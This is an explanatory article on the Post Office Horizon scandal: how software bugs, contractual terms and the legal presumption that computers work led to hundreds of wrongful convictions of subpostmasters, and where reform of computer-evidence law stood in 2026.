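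One fault came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. A subpostmistress was recording £8,000 in cash that she had moved to a smaller branch. The screen didn't advance, so she kept pressing Enter. Horizon recorded four transfers instead of one, and £24,000 seemed to be missing. Fujitsu then found 112 similar incidents at 88 branches, going back to 2010. The Post Office had corrected most of them at the time, which shows that people could find such errors when they looked.

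Fujitsu staff could also add, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. In the older version of Horizon, some of the entries they added looked as if they came from the branch, so the accounts alone could not prove who had made an entry. Nobody has established that remote changes caused a large share of the shortfalls.

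### Audit data behind a contract

Better evidence existed. The High Court described a secure audit store that was meant to hold a complete record of activity in each branch, including every keystroke. At Dalmellington, such a record could show that one person had pressed Enter four times on the same screen rather than making four separate transfers.

Fujitsu held this data, and the Post Office had to request it through an audit record query. In later years the contract allowed 720 queries a year before Fujitsu charged extra, which is about one query per branch every 17 years for a network of roughly 12,000 branches. Subpostmasters had no right to make these queries themselves. When the Court of Appeal reviewed 42 convictions in 2021, it found that in many of the cases the Post Office had not obtained the data.

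The extracts could also mislead the people who read them. In 2013 Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, examined a reversed payment of £76 at Lepton in Yorkshire. The records available to her made it look as though the subpostmaster had reversed it, but a Fujitsu engineer established that Horizon had done so automatically after losing its connection. Rose warned that colleagues might misinterpret the same kind of data in prosecutions.

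Under their contract with the Post Office, subpostmasters were responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and the Post Office treated almost any unexplained shortfall as such a loss. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall. A subpostmaster could pay, or accept the debt and call a helpline. Some signed accounts they knew were wrong so that they could open the next morning, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

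In an earlier judgment in 2019, Fraser ruled that the Post Office had to help look for the cause of a shortfall and investigate it fairly before demanding money. The contract had therefore protected subpostmasters all along, but establishing this took 20 years and an expensive lawsuit. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million. About £46 million of that went to legal costs and the investors who funded the case, leaving roughly £20,000 for each claimant.

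### How shortfalls became convictions

In England any organisation can bring a private prosecution, so the Post Office was often the prosecutor as well as the alleged victim and the investigator. It depended on Fujitsu for evidence that the software worked.

Seema Misra, a subpostmistress in Surrey, blamed Horizon for her branch's shortfall at her trial in 2010. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu had described a bug that made shortfalls disappear from a branch's own screen, but the jury never heard about it. The bug didn't explain Misra's shortfall, because it was in the new version of Horizon and she had used the old one, but it would have shown the jury that Horizon could get accounts wrong. The jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's expert witness had failed to disclose bugs he knew about.

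The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon evidence. The professional body BCS gives the same figure for prosecutions, so the exact number of convictions is uncertain. The Post Office brought about 700 of the cases, and other prosecutors the rest. The figure seems to exclude about 100 others whom the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted over benefits, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

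The number of convictions alone should have raised suspicion. Mayer Brown counts only 90 in the previous 11 years, so the rate rose from about eight a year to more than 50. Better detection of real theft could explain some of this, but a sevenfold rise after new software was introduced was a reason to test the software. Anyone with the yearly figures could have noticed the rise without access to the code.

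The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Ordinary appeals were too slow to correct errors on this scale, even after a court had explained what was wrong with the evidence. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions at once through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024. The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

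### The presumption that computers work

English criminal law used to require proof that a computer was working before a court could use its output. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 imposed this condition, and the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing it in 1997 (Christie, 2023). *Law relating to computer generated evidence* (De Silva, 2024) reports that the Commission thought section 69 missed the major causes of inaccurate evidence and was becoming harder to comply with as technology advanced.

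The repeal took effect in 2000, the Law Gazette reports. Since then courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A parking company, for instance, doesn't have to call an engineer every time it relies on the clock in a ticket machine. The presumption works badly when the accuser holds all the evidence of faults. A subpostmaster needed records of known bugs to cast doubt on Horizon, but nobody would take a request for those records seriously until the subpostmaster had already done so.

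It is uncertain how much damage the presumption did. The website Post Office Scandal says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. It may still have influenced lawyers who advised their clients to plead guilty. But prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that could help the defence, and the Post Office broke that duty. Section 69 might not have saved anyone either, because a Fujitsu employee could have signed a statement that the system was working properly. A defendant would have needed the bug records to contradict that statement.

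### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption between January and April that year. Computer Weekly reports that Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who has long argued for reform, wants a code of practice for judges and lawyers that experts regularly update, and that the Horizon trial judge sees no simple replacement for the current rules. In September 2026, the Ministry's page still listed only a closed call for evidence.

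Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law sooner. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The campaign group JUSTICE supported admissibility requirements of this kind in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). In March she moved a milder version, which would have abolished the presumption but allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. A disputed Horizon shortfall would normally have needed an expert under this version, unlike the ticket machine's clock.

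She withdrew the amendment, and the Bill has since become law. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-time campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He also cited a letter from her about other countries, such as France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered.

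Those rules had not changed the presumption by the summer. Neither the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 20th March, 2026* (2026) nor its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* had an item on computer evidence. In June the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, the committee could make prosecutors disclose more, but abolishing the presumption would take a court ruling or an Act of Parliament. The explanatory note to *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, lists no change on computer evidence.

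AI makes the presumption harder to apply. If a language model labels a teacher's income "irregular", the label may be wrong even though the computer is operating exactly as its developer intended. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes tiers of scrutiny for different kinds of software, with probabilistic AI in one of them. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered a new Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, but in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) it recommends no action for now and promises further study.

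The dispute now extends to Capture, the software some branches used before Horizon. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it. He said the Post Office originally had no information about the system, so campaigners had to piece together how it worked. The accused subpostmistress had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the outcome.

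### Technical, contractual and legal failures

It helps to ask of each failure whether correcting it alone would have prevented most of the convictions.

| Failure | Kind | Would correcting it alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs created false shortfalls | Technical | Probably, but no developer can promise a large system without bugs |
| Fujitsu staff could add entries that seemed to come from the branch | Technical | No, because bugs could cause shortfalls without remote access |
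| Horizon offered no way to dispute a shortfall | Technical, following a business decision | Perhaps, if disputed debts had stayed open until someone investigated |
| Fujitsu held the audit data, and the contract limited free requests | Contractual | No, because the Post Office could still have chosen not to ask |
| The Post Office made subpostmasters pay for unexplained shortfalls | Contractual | In many cases, because it would have had to find a cause first |
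| The Post Office did not disclose known bugs | Legal | In many cases, because defendants could have challenged the evidence |
| Courts presumed that the computer was working | Legal | Uncertain, because defendants would still have needed the bug records |

The Horizon case partly supports both sides of the argument between design and policy. Horizon's accounts could not show who had made an entry, which a better system could have fixed. But a detailed record existed, and the people with access to it had little reason to consult it. A tamper-evident audit store would have gone just as unread. Stronger legal duties might not have been enough either, since the Post Office broke its existing duty of disclosure.

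Random checks would have needed few resources. If an independent accountant had used 300 of the 720 yearly queries to check shortfalls picked at random, the first year's sample would very probably have included one caused by software, even if software had caused only 1% of shortfalls. The checks would not have depended on a subpostmaster suspecting a bug first. But the accountant would still have had to recognise the fault in the data, which Rose did at Lepton only with a Fujitsu engineer's help.
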